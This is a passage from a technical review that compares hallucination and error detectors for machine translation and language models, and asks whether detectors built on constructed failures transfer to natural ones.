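The model's probability did no better than guessing on English-Chinese and worse on German-English. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, however, Guerreiro and colleagues found that a length-adjusted version of the same measure was the best available detector that does not need a reference. The subject matter may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues noticed that faithful translations with rare words could have low probabilities, while hallucinations made of common words could have high ones. Rare words are presumably more common in legislation from outside a model's training domain than in the in-domain text that Guerreiro and colleagues used. Because a baseline can do poorly on one natural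 test set and well on another, a poor result on one set is not enough to dismiss it.

Xu and colleagues also removed groups of features and retrained. Without staticity, the AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.766 on German-English and from 0.965 to 0.800 on English-Chinese. Without the contributions of the first and last tokens, the AUROC barely changed (0.927 and 0.961). These contributions did help at the fixed cut-off on German-English, where the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 81.2 to 74.4 without them. Nearly all the ranking ability therefore came from staticity. The local source contribution hypothesis got much weaker support, because the token contributions reflect it only indirectly and added little.

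The detector's false alarm rate was highest for incomprehensible translations whose phrases still matched the source, followed by incomplete translations. It also missed some hallucinations, including one in which the model translated a German clause about goods sent to an exhibition as "in which you will be exclusive". Xu and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to rare or unfamiliar tokens in the source rather than to abnormal behaviour during translation. If they are right, these hallucinations have a different origin, and their attributions may look normal.

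### Domain shift

Xu and colleagues argue that their detector handles a change of subject matter better than detectors that rely on large pre-trained models. They consider legislation more different from the training text than TED talks are. XLM-R's AUROC fell from 0.933 on the talks to 0.456 on the legislation, while that of their LRP detector fell only from 0.965 to 0.914.

The gap is large, but the comparison also changes the language pair, the translation model and the share of hallucinations. The training data differed too. XLM-R learned from synthetic errors and the LRP detector from a translation model's own errors, so XLM-R's collapse may be partly due to its training examples. A researcher could isolate the effect of subject matter by testing both detectors on news and legislation translated by the same German-English model.

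Xu and colleagues print two German sentences from this test set, both entirely in capitals, and title-casing was one of their edits. If capitals are common among the hallucinations, these natural failures may resemble the constructed ones more than most natural failures do. Reporting the scores separately for sentences in ordinary case would show whether this matters.

### When failures are rare

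Precision depends on how common failures are. Take an invented detector that flags 80% of failures and 5% of successes, and apply it to 10,000 outputs:

| Share of failures | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 94% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% |

The detector has the same recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC in both rows. But almost all of its alarms are correct in the balanced data, while six out of seven are wrong when failures are rare.

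The same calculation can be applied to the LRP detector's real results on English-Chinese, which imply that it flagged about 4.6% of the non-hallucinations. If it kept this false positive rate and its recall of 85.6% on text where 1% of translations are hallucinations, its precision would fall from 87.5% to about 16%. This estimate may be too low, because the test set contains more poor translations that are easy to mistake for hallucinations than ordinary text does.

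A researcher who knows roughly how rare failures are can adjust the cut-off without any natural labels. If a network trained on balanced data gives well-calibrated probabilities, the odds for text with 1% failures are

new odds = old odds × 0.01/0.99.

An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. After the correction, the odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, which is a failure probability of about 8%. The original output would have to be 0.99 for the corrected probability to reach one half. The correction assumes that failures and successes otherwise look the same as they did in the constructed data.

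Xu and colleagues ran a small test under such conditions, translating 10,000 random English news sentences into Chinese and reading the 20 translations that each detector ranked as most suspicious. Nine of LRP's 20 were hallucinations, as were nine of XLM-R's and seven of LASER's. They then raised the cut-offs until each detector flagged 1% of the translations, and kept only those that two detectors flagged. Precision was 89% for LRP with LASER and 83% for LRP with XLM-R, consistent with 8 hallucinations among 9 translations and 10 among 12. Nobody read the remaining translations, so it is unclear how many hallucinations these combinations missed.

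A researcher can also set the cut-off on good translations alone. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, did this for a measure of how unevenly attention is spread over the source:

s = ½ × Σᵢ |πᵢ − 1/n|

Here πᵢ is the share of attention on source token i, averaged over the output, and n is the number of source tokens. Average shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give a score of 0.10, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45. The paper sets the cut-off above at least 98% of the scores of held-out good translations, which directly limits false alarms. Its detector combines this score with a comparison to the attention of good translations, and the paper reports that it beat all earlier detectors based on a translation model's internals.

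This is some evidence that natural hallucinations depend on few source tokens, although attention weights are a poor stand-in for contributions. A researcher who sets a cut-off this way should report that it uses natural successes, because the rule no longer comes from constructed data alone.

### How much of the attainable gain carries over

A transferred detector's AUROC is easier to judge next to that of a detector trained on natural failures. Suppose the transferred detector reaches 0.80 and the natural one 0.85. Since guessing gives 0.50, the share of the attainable gain that transfer recovers is

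(0.80 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%.

The recovered gain is only as reliable as the two AUROCs used to calculate it. With 111 failures and 297 successes, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.027 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.85. Even if the natural detector's AUROC of 0.85 were exact, the recovered gain could be anywhere from 71% to 100%. When the natural detector is close to chance, the ratio is almost meaningless. A natural detector with too little training data will also have a low AUROC, which makes transfer look better than it is and can push the recovered gain above 100%.

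Xu and colleagues did not train a detector on natural failures, although they could have done so with five-fold testing on their 408 and 423 labelled translations. Their recovered gain is therefore unknown. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the recovered gain is at least 0.414/0.5 ≈ 83% for German-English and 0.465/0.5 = 93% for English-Chinese, apart from sampling error. A detector trained on natural failures could have ranked these translations only somewhat better.

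### Low source contribution detects natural hallucinations

The constructed English-Chinese failures were evidence against the low source contribution hypothesis. But Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) found in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* that low source contribution is an excellent sign of the most severe natural hallucinations.

They used the German-English collection from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* and the model that had produced its translations. For each translation, they used ALTI+ to calculate the source contribution at every output token, then took the average. They compared this average with the model's length-adjusted probability and with LaBSE, a separate model that measures how close in meaning two sentences in different languages are. They measured each detector's precision at the cut-off where it caught 90% of the hallucinations.

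| Detector | All hallucinations: AUROC | Precision at 90% recall | Fully detached: AUROC | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source contribution | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| Model's probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |

For fully detached hallucinations, source contribution did about as well as LaBSE and had twice the precision of the model's probability. It was much less useful for all hallucinations together. To catch 90% of them, the detector had to flag about two-thirds of the collection, and its precision was 12.5%, hardly better than the roughly 9% it would get by flagging everything. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over the output hides hallucinations that affect only part of a translation. The partly detached hallucinations fell into two groups, one with scores like those of fully detached hallucinations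 and the other with scores like those of ordinary errors.

None of the ten methods that Guerreiro and colleagues used to select translations for the collection measured source contribution, so the result is not circular. But the researchers did select some translations because the model gave them low probability. Some of those translations are correct, which puts the probability baseline at a disadvantage.

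Under the protocol above, this tests ranking. The expected direction came from failures constructed with random prefixes (Voita and colleagues) and unknown-word tokens (Ferrando and colleagues). The detector is a single number, so nothing needed fitting. But Dale and colleagues did not test whether a cut-off transfers, because they used natural labels to find the cut-off for 90% recall.

They also used source contribution to replace bad translations. The model produced ten alternatives for each sentence, with some of its neurons randomly switched off, and they picked the one with the highest source contribution. Human annotators judged the results for 200 sentences, 55% of which had originally led to hallucinations. All three selection methods reduced the number of hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and source contribution reduced it about as much as COMET-QE. Because the alternatives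 all translate the same sentence, differences between source sentences cannot explain this result. But the human evaluation did not include a random choice among the ten, so some of the improvement may come from translating again.

### Method, model or kind of failure

The results of Xu and colleagues and Dale and colleagues conflict less directly than they seem to. Xu and colleagues measured source contribution on constructed failures but not, as far as they report, on natural ones. Their detector could not use it because the token contributions are divided by their total and cosine similarity ignores overall size. A natural hallucination could therefore be static and also have a low source contribution. We still need to explain why source contribution was slightly high in one set of hallucinations and very low in another.

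Xu and colleagues used LRP to measure attribution, while Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ because it needs less computation. Both methods gave low source contributions after edits to the output, so the choice of method is probably not the main explanation. It remains a possible one because Dale and colleagues did not report LRP scores for comparison.

The models differ in language pair and training data. Xu and colleagues trained their English-Chinese model on 18 million sentence pairs, while the German-English model in Dale and colleagues' study was trained on about 3.9 million. Xu and colleagues also had a German-English model, trained on 5 million pairs. They had already computed its attributions, and its average source contributions on constructed and natural hallucinations would have been very helpful here.

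The most plausible explanation is the kind of failure, since *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* traced constructed and natural hallucinations to different origins in training. Many of the fully detached hallucinations in the German-English collection are stock sentences, such as the one about friendly staff. Once a model has started such a sentence, it can finish it using only the words it has already generated, which would lower the source contribution. After a misspelling, the model may instead keep relying on the source but stay fixed on a few of its tokens.

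Some evidence counts against this explanation. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro and colleagues provoked hallucinations with misspellings, capitals and insertions. Their detector for natural hallucinations, which flags a translation if its ALTI+ source contribution is very low or if it repeats phrases, would also have flagged more than 85% of these. If most of them had a low source contribution, edits to the source can produce it too, and the English-Chinese result may be peculiar to that model or to LRP. However, Guerreiro and colleagues did not report how many cases each part of the detector caught, and many may have been flagged for repetition, because conventional translation models often repeated characters endlessly under these edits. The sample was also small. If they edited each seed sentence once in each of the three ways, their published rates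 imply only about 120 hallucinations across four models and 31 languages.

Guerreiro and colleagues released the German-English model and its natural hallucinations. A researcher could settle most of this by editing source sentences to provoke more hallucinations in the same model, then measuring source contribution in the natural and provoked hallucinations with both LRP and ALTI+.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
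|---|---|
| Both methods give low values for natural failures only | Kind of failure |
| ALTI+ gives low values for both kinds, LRP for neither | Attribution method |
| Both methods give low values for both kinds | Model or language pair |

Whatever explains the conflict, a researcher who tested the three hypotheses on the English-Chinese pairs and kept only the successful ones would have dropped a very good sign of fully detached natural hallucinations. The natural test should therefore include the patterns that failed on constructed data, with their original direction and labeled as rejected. Adding them takes almost no extra computation, because the same attributions supply all the scores.

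## What language-model studies found about transfer

Xu and colleagues showed that a detector built on provoked translation errors could find natural ones. Studies of large language models have looked for similarly general signs of error, but most of them test transfer between tasks or datasets, not from provoked errors to natural ones. Several also use *probes*, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, instead of attributions. A probe can show that the hidden states contain information about errors, but it doesn't measure how much each token or part of the model contributed to an output.

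### Inserted hallucinations and the model's own

An early probe study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), compared artificial and natural errors directly. Llama-2-13B, an open model from that year, summarised news articles, continued conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from lists of attributes. Three annotators read each response and marked any words that the source did not support.

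People, not the model, wrote the responses used for the artificial errors. The summaries came from an existing collection in which people had edited human-written summaries to make them wrong. For the other two tasks, the researchers kept a human-written response and changed the source so that it contradicted the response. For example, one response described Elvis as one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, and the researchers changed "most significant cultural icons" in the source to "least well-known musicians". They then fed the source and the response to the model and recorded its hidden states as it processed them.

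These errors are synthetic, so this test differs slightly from the one Xu and colleagues ran, where the model made every mistake itself. But this test does keep the task fixed while changing the origin of the errors.

The probe takes the hidden states h₁ to hₙ of the response's tokens at one layer, averages them, and turns the average into a probability of hallucination:

h̄ = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

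p = σ(w · h̄)

The learned vector q sets how much each token counts in the average, the learned vector w is the direction in the hidden states associated with hallucination, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. CH-Wang and colleagues trained one probe for the attention part and one for the feed-forward part of every layer, then combined all their predictions.

The table gives F1 scores on natural hallucinations. "Guessing" means flagging responses at random, at the rate that gave the best F1 on separate natural data.

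| Task | Natural responses with a hallucination | Guessing | Probe trained on natural errors | Probe trained on artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 28% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Conversation | 70% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Restaurants | 54% | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

An F1 of 0.83 is barely higher than the score from flagging everything when 70% of the examples are hallucinations. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of hallucinations, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.82 when p = 0.70.

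On summaries, the probe trained on artificial errors recovered about 72% of the attainable gain over guessing (0.23/0.32). It recovered about 27% on conversation (0.04/0.15) and none on restaurants. The amount of training data doesn't explain this order, because the artificial training set was smaller than the natural one only for summaries, where transfer worked best.

Transfer from natural to artificial errors worked much better. Probes trained on natural errors reached an F1 of 0.90 on the artificial conversations and 0.94 on the artificial restaurant descriptions, close to the 0.95 and 0.99 of probes trained on artificial errors. Flagging every response would give 0.67, because half of the artificial responses were unfaithful. On the same two tasks, probes trained on artificial errors were little or no better than guessing on natural ones, and a researcher who builds a pattern from artificial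 errors needs transfer in that direction. One possible reason for the difference is that the artificial errors were more blatant.

On summaries, the probe trained on natural errors had an F1 of only 0.17 when tested on artificial ones. If at least half of what it flagged was wrong, it caught about 10% of the errors. It may still have ranked wrong summaries above correct ones, with nearly all the scores below its cut-off. F1 doesn't show whether it did, and CH-Wang and colleagues did not report AUROCs, which would. They suggest that the annotators of the two collections may have defined errors differently.

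They also tested transfer between tasks, using only natural errors and equal amounts of training data:

| Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on summaries | Trained on conversation | Trained on restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 | – | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Conversation | 0.93 | 0.84 | – | 0.81 |
| Restaurants | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.71 | – |

CH-Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes do not generalise between tasks. This is true for the restaurant task and mostly true for conversation, but it understates transfer to summaries, where probes trained on the other tasks scored within 0.05 of one trained on summaries. The researchers suggested that each probe may have learned peculiarities of its training task, in which case training on many more tasks could help, or that there may be no consistent sign of hallucination to find.

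The two tables suggest that training on artificial errors from the same task lowered performance about as much as training on natural errors from a different task. On summaries, artificial errors from the same task gave 0.66, and natural errors from other tasks gave 0.65 to 0.67. On conversation, the figures were 0.83 and 0.81 to 0.84. The comparison is loose because the training sets differed in size.

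It is also unclear how closely these probes track the process that produces an error. CH-Wang and colleagues fed the 13-billion-parameter model's responses to the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions and trained probes on those models' hidden states. The probes worked about as well, although neither model had made the errors. A probe may therefore detect a mismatch between source and response that any competent model encodes when reading them. An attribution study is meant to explain why the model wrote the response, so its patterns could transfer better or worse than the probes do.

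### Error signatures in reasoning steps

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) uses attributions to try to detect wrong steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from 2024. The method is called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification.

Zhao and colleagues used expressions in Boolean logic, which combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not"; arithmetic expressions such as (7\*((5+9)+7)); and the school-level word problems of GSM8K. They call the first two sets synthetic because a program generated the problems. The model made every error itself, without anyone editing a problem to cause one. The study therefore tests transfer between tasks, from natural failures to other natural failures.

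A larger model judged whether each step was correct. For the generated problems, the researchers kept only the labels that a program confirmed. They discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because it is unclear whether a later step counts as correct if it calculates correctly from a wrong number. Errors were rare, at 0.2% of 126,624 Boolean steps, 1.2% of 155,434 arithmetic steps and 6.6% of 8,737 GSM8K steps.

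To trace a step, they first replaced the feed-forward part of every layer with a *transcoder*, a network that imitates the original part using only a few active *features*, here at most 128 of 131,072 per layer. Researchers can often interpret a feature, for instance as representing multiplication. The nodes of the attribution graph are input tokens, active features and possible next tokens, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another.

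Zhao and colleagues kept the part of each graph that carried about 80% of the influence and summarised it in statistics. These included the number of active features, the strength of their activation, how densely the graph was connected, the length of the shortest path from input to output, and the model's confidence in its next token. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these statistics whether a step was wrong. The table shows the classifier's AUROC for each combination of training and test problems.

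| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

Each baseline in the bottom row is a score from the model's final logits and needs no examples of errors. In five of the six tests on an unfamiliar task, the classifier did worse than the baseline. The exception was the classifier trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean logic. Zhao and colleagues concluded that errors leave signatures specific to each domain.

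Transfer was worse between some tasks than others. Between the two generated tasks, the classifier recovered about 45% of the attainable gain in both directions. From arithmetic to GSM8K, it recovered about 35%, although GSM8K problems consist largely of arithmetic. From Boolean logic to GSM8K, the AUROC was below 0.5, so some of the statistics may even predict opposite outcomes in the two tasks. The generated tasks both use nested brackets that the model simplifies one at a time, and the classifier may have learned signs of trouble with that format.

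The weak results for training on GSM8K are harder to interpret because the classifier may have had too few errors to learn from. Only about 580 of the GSM8K steps were wrong, compared with nearly 1,900 in arithmetic.

Even within one task, the AUROC overstates how well the method works in practice. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier had to flag 37% of the correct ones. Because only 1.2% of steps were wrong, it raised about 32 false alarms for every error it caught.

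The attribution statistics beat probes on the same steps. Probes on the hidden states reached only 0.53 to 0.56 on the three tasks, even when trained and tested on the same task. For Boolean logic and GSM8K, the best layer to probe was the embedding layer, which looks up each token before any further processing. This suggests that these probes picked up almost no useful signal. A stronger probe might have narrowed the gap.

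Zhao and colleagues also changed the model's features to correct two errors. In the expression (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 correctly but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding them. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In (-(5+(4\*9))), the model had calculated −1 − 41 = −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made the model write −1 × 41 = −41.

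These cases show that a single feature can determine which operation the model performs next. They are weaker evidence about the error signatures, because the classifier uses statistics of the whole graph, while the researchers changed one feature chosen for its meaning. Silencing a multiplication feature would probably also make the model less likely to multiply where multiplying is correct. The researchers did not report how often such changes fix errors or spoil correct steps.

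### Wrong answers with the documents at hand

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to compare right and wrong answers in this setting.

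They took questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three collections whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered the questions, and a second model judged its answers. For each collection, they built graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and all the wrong answers were natural failures. The researchers also traced influence through transcoder features, but they merged the features at each token position, so their graphs show influence between tokens.

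They compared the graphs on six measures:

- the longest path through the graph;
- the average number of edges per token;
- the density, meaning the share of possible edges that exist;
- the share of token triples with no edges among them;
- the share of triples in which two tokens both point to the third;
- the highest PageRank of any token, a measure of how much influence flows through a single hub.

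On all three collections, the graphs of wrong answers had shorter paths, fewer edges, more disconnected triples, fewer triples with converging edges, and a stronger central hub. Guo and colleagues describe the computation behind wrong answers as shallow, fragmented and overly concentrated. They report similar differences in a second model, Qwen3-8B.

Four of the six differences could come from the single fact that right answers have more edges, so these are not six independent findings. Adding edges to a graph without changing its tokens raises the average number of edges and the density, cannot increase the number of disconnected triples, and cannot shorten the longest path. Density also depends on length. A graph of 100 tokens and 500 edges has a density of about 5%, while one of 200 tokens and 1,000 edges has a density of about 2.5%, although the average number of edges per token is the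 same.

Length alone can't easily explain the results, because longer texts would tend to have longer paths but lower density, while right answers had longer paths and higher density. Question difficulty is a more serious alternative, since wrong answers presumably come more often from hard questions, which may produce different graphs even when the model gets them right. Comparing right and wrong answers to equally hard questions, or sampling several answers to the same question, would help test this.

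Guo and colleagues trained a separate neural network detector to classify the graphs in each collection, using 500 graphs for training and validation and the other 500 for testing. On average, the detectors were 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. This is probably a relative gain, because Guo and colleagues also describe a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement. They did not report a test of transfer, although running the HotpotQA detector on MuSiQue would have been a simple one because the graphs already existed.

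Guo and colleagues built one artificial condition. For 667 MuSiQue questions, they combined useful and useless passages in the prompt, then examined how much influence ran between different groups of tokens. When the model answered correctly, more influence stayed within the question in the early layers. When it failed, more went directly from the question to words in the answer that matched the retrieved text. The researchers interpreted this failure pattern as the model relying on passages that resemble the question without understanding the question.

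To act on this, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved text in the early layers. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated words by 1.5. This raised accuracy on the 667 questions from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. For example, when asked which role the singer of a certain song plays in the film *Country Strong*, the model had given only the singer's name, Tim McGraw. After the change, it also named his character, James Canter.

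The gain is evidence that attention in these places affects the answers, but Guo and colleagues measured it on the same questions that had suggested the change. They also did not try comparable changes in other places. A researcher could use this condition to test transfer properly by fitting a rule to the influence patterns on the mixed prompts and applying it to wrong answers on ordinary MuSiQue prompts, but Guo and colleagues did not do this.

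### Whether the two graph studies conflict

Zhao and colleagues found that the signs of error change from task to task, while Guo and colleagues, who studied retrieval, found the same signs in three datasets. Both findings can be right, because Guo and colleagues meant something much weaker by "the same signs".

Guo and colleagues compared averages, so they tested only whether differences keep their sign. Zhao and colleagues tested ranking, which is stricter. A fitted classifier can fail the ranking test if, for example, the most useful statistic in the old task is nearly useless in the new one, or if correct steps in the new task have the values that marked errors in the old one.

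The studies also differ in how similar their datasets are. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue all require a model to combine facts from several passages of text. Boolean logic and word problems have much less in common. If the generated arithmetic and Boolean problems counted as one domain, Zhao and colleagues would have found moderate transfer within it as well.

Finally, the graphs describe different moments. Zhao and colleagues built each graph for a single reasoning step, at the step's last token, after the model had written the error. Guo and colleagues summarised how evidence reaches an answer. A retrieval failure can consist of ignoring most of the evidence, which would plausibly leave a sparse graph, but a model can get a sum wrong without ignoring anything.

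Each group could test this explanation with data it already has. If the retrieval detector worked across all three question collections, the signs of error would be stable within a type of task. If it failed there too, stable averages would have wrongly suggested transfer.

### Near-chance results and a shortcut

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested several detectors that use a model's internal states. Most were probes, but one, ReDeEP, combines a model's attention to retrieved text with a measure of how much the model's feed-forward layers change the prediction. Neither quantity divides up an output score, so ReDeEP isn't strictly an attribution method, though it is closer to one than a probe is.

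ReDeEP achieved leading results on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses to question-answering, summarisation and data-to-text tasks. For Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.732 on the whole collection but only 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summarisation and 0.395 on data-to-text. A detector can score higher overall than on any single task if error rates differ between tasks, because recognising the task then helps it predict which responses contain errors.

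Dubanowska and colleagues built a rule that flagged every data-to-text response and no others, regardless of whether the responses were correct. Its AUROC was 0.712.

This number follows from the error rates. In the test data, 82% of the data-to-text responses contained hallucinations, compared with about 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries. If the three tasks have the same number of responses, the rule flags 0.82/(0.82 + 0.35 + 0.34) ≈ 54% of the hallucinations and 0.18/(0.18 + 0.65 + 0.66) ≈ 12% of the correct responses. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of the share of hallucinations it flags and the share of correct responses it doesn't flag, or (0.54 + 0.88)/2 ≈ 0.71.

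A detector with access to internal states could easily learn this shortcut. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a structured data format, and a simple probe on the last layer recognised those prompts perfectly.

The researchers then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
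|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Classifier on sparse features | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA, a neural-network probe | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |

All five fell almost to chance on the new dataset. The drop looks larger than it is because the shortcut inflates the RAGTruth scores. The linear probe's scores on individual RAGTruth tasks, 0.64 to 0.69, are a fairer starting point, but it still lost nearly all of its ability.

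Transfer tests between the three RAGTruth tasks gave similar results. Of the 24 AUROCs for detectors trained on one task and tested on another, 22 lay between 0.44 and 0.57. But with the same settings, most detectors also did poorly on the task they were trained on. The linear probe, for example, reached only 0.56 to 0.60. These tests are weak evidence about transfer, because most detectors had hardly any ability to carry over.

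ReDeEP has settings to tune but no classifier to train, and how much performance it lost in transfer depended on which dataset it was tuned on. Using Llama-3-8B, Dubanowska and colleagues tuned it on RAGTruth and tested it on Dolly, another retrieval dataset. Its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.62 when tuned on Dolly. When they tested it on RAGTruth, tuning on Dolly instead of RAGTruth lowered the AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.72. The shortcut may explain the smaller drop, since a detector tuned on Dolly can still benefit from the different error rates in RAGTruth.

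The study changes tasks and datasets and does not isolate the effect of changing where errors come from, but its check still applies to constructed failures. A researcher who pools misspelled, title-cased and lengthened inputs should test how well the type of edit alone predicts failure. If one edit causes failures much more often than the others, a detector could score well by recognising that edit.

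### Cross-domain results from SpikeScore

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, report much better results across domains, although they started from SAPLMA, one of the probes that fell close to chance on SQuAD. After the model answered, they continued the conversation with prepared follow-up prompts, up to 20 responses in total, and used the probe to score each response rather than only the first answer. They expected the model to contradict itself more when its first answer was wrong.

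If Sₖ is the probe's score for response k, their SpikeScore is

max over k of |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|.

This value is large when the score jumps and immediately falls back, or drops and immediately recovers. Scores of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 give |0.2 − 1.6 + 0.3| = 1.1. Steadily rising scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 give 0, although their average is higher.

The formula suggests why this measure might still work in a new domain. Suppose the probe scores everything 0.15 higher on a new subject. The first conversation then has scores of 0.45, 0.95 and 0.35, but its SpikeScore is still 1.1 because the constant cancels. A fixed cut-off on the scores themselves would have given wrong results. Reversing the probe's scores also leaves SpikeScore unchanged, since replacing each S with 1 − S changes only the sign inside the absolute value. The measure would fail if the probe gave nearly the same score to every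 response on the new subject, because there would be no spikes.

Deng and colleagues trained the probe on each of six datasets in turn and tested it on the other five. The datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversation and mathematics. They used two models from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average SpikeScore was more than twice as high after a hallucinated answer as after a correct one, whichever dataset they trained on. They report that the method outperformed both standard detectors and ones designed to generalise.

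That average pools the five test datasets, so the RAGTruth problem could recur if some datasets have both more errors and more fluctuation. The hallucinated answers also had a larger spread of SpikeScores. Separate results for each dataset are therefore stronger evidence than the pooled average.

SpikeScore is still a probe method, and its test covers a change of domain. In both domains, the errors are the model's own answers to ordinary questions, and the follow-up prompts come only after the error. The test doesn't show whether a probe trained on constructed failures would produce the same spikes. To test this with the existing method, a researcher could train the probe on reworded questions that a model gets wrong, continue conversations about unedited questions, and see whether natural errors still produce larger spikes.

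Measuring change within one output, instead of an absolute level, may also be useful for attributions. Staticity, the strongest feature in the translation detector, works this way too. Such measures may transfer better because each output is its own baseline, but nobody has tested this across these studies.

### The case for artificial training data

The probe study gives some support to training detectors on artificial errors. On natural hallucinations, the probes that CH-Wang and colleagues trained on artificial errors did about as well as other available methods:

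| Method | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on artificial errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Model's own probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Asking ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The probe trained on artificial errors matched the model's probability, which is a reasonable result because the researchers had used natural labels to choose the probability's cut-off. However, the probability takes very little computation, and on restaurants all three methods were close to guessing. Producing the artificial errors also took more work than expected. CH-Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the facts for the conversations, but they had to correct many of its attempts by hand and later called the procedure inefficient.

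Zhao and colleagues also trained one classifier on all three kinds of problem. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.706, compared with 0.702 for a classifier trained on GSM8K alone. This difference is too small to support their suggestion that the generated problems may have helped, and two other measures of performance got slightly worse. On Boolean logic, the combined classifier did clearly worse than the specialised one, at 0.652 against 0.759.

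This result also doesn't show that artificial data can replace natural data, because the combined training set included GSM8K. Without GSM8K, the classifiers trained on generated problems scored 0.444 and 0.570. A more useful experiment would start with many constructed failures, add 10, 50 and then 200 natural ones, and compare each detector with one trained on the natural examples alone. That would show how much the constructed failures reduce the number of natural labels needed.

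## Why a pattern fails to transfer, or only seems to

A pattern found in constructed failures can be useless on natural ones even if the researcher measured it well. It can also seem to work on natural failures when it only reflects a simpler property, such as their length. These problems have different causes, which affect the data differently, so a few extra comparisons can usually narrow down the cause.

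### The failures have different origins

A model may make constructed and natural errors for unrelated reasons. In translation, *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* provides the best evidence for this. It links provoked hallucinations to memorised training sentences and natural ones to wrong sentence pairs in the training data.

Two further checks supported the link with memorisation. As the researchers restricted their sample to sentences with higher memorisation values, inserted words caused more hallucinations. They then repeated the comparison using only sentences that at least four of their ten models had not trained on, which makes the memorisation values more accurate. In this comparison, the random sentences led to no hallucinations.

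The model's attention also differed between the two sets of sentences, with an average entropy of 1.85 for memorised sentences and 2.70 for random ones. If these figures use natural logarithms, attention spread evenly over about 6 and 15 tokens would give the same values. Earlier researchers had seen concentrated attention in hallucinations, but here it seems to be a property of memorised sentences in general. A researcher who compares provoked hallucinations with good translations of other sentences could therefore mistake a sign of memorisation for a sign of failure. That sign would then be missing from natural failures on unfamiliar text.

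To study natural hallucinations, the researchers damaged the training data. They trained one model on 160,000 clean German-English pairs and four others on the same pairs plus about 21,000 wrong ones. They read each model's translations of 21 German sentences.

| Wrong pairs added to the training data | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| Different sources, each with a different unrelated translation | 7 hallucinations, none of them repetitive |
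| Different sources sharing 21 unrelated translations | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training translation |
| The 21 test sentences, each with 1,000 different unrelated translations | 16 repetitive hallucinations |
| The 21 test sentences, each always with the same wrong translation | The model reproduced the wrong translations perfectly |

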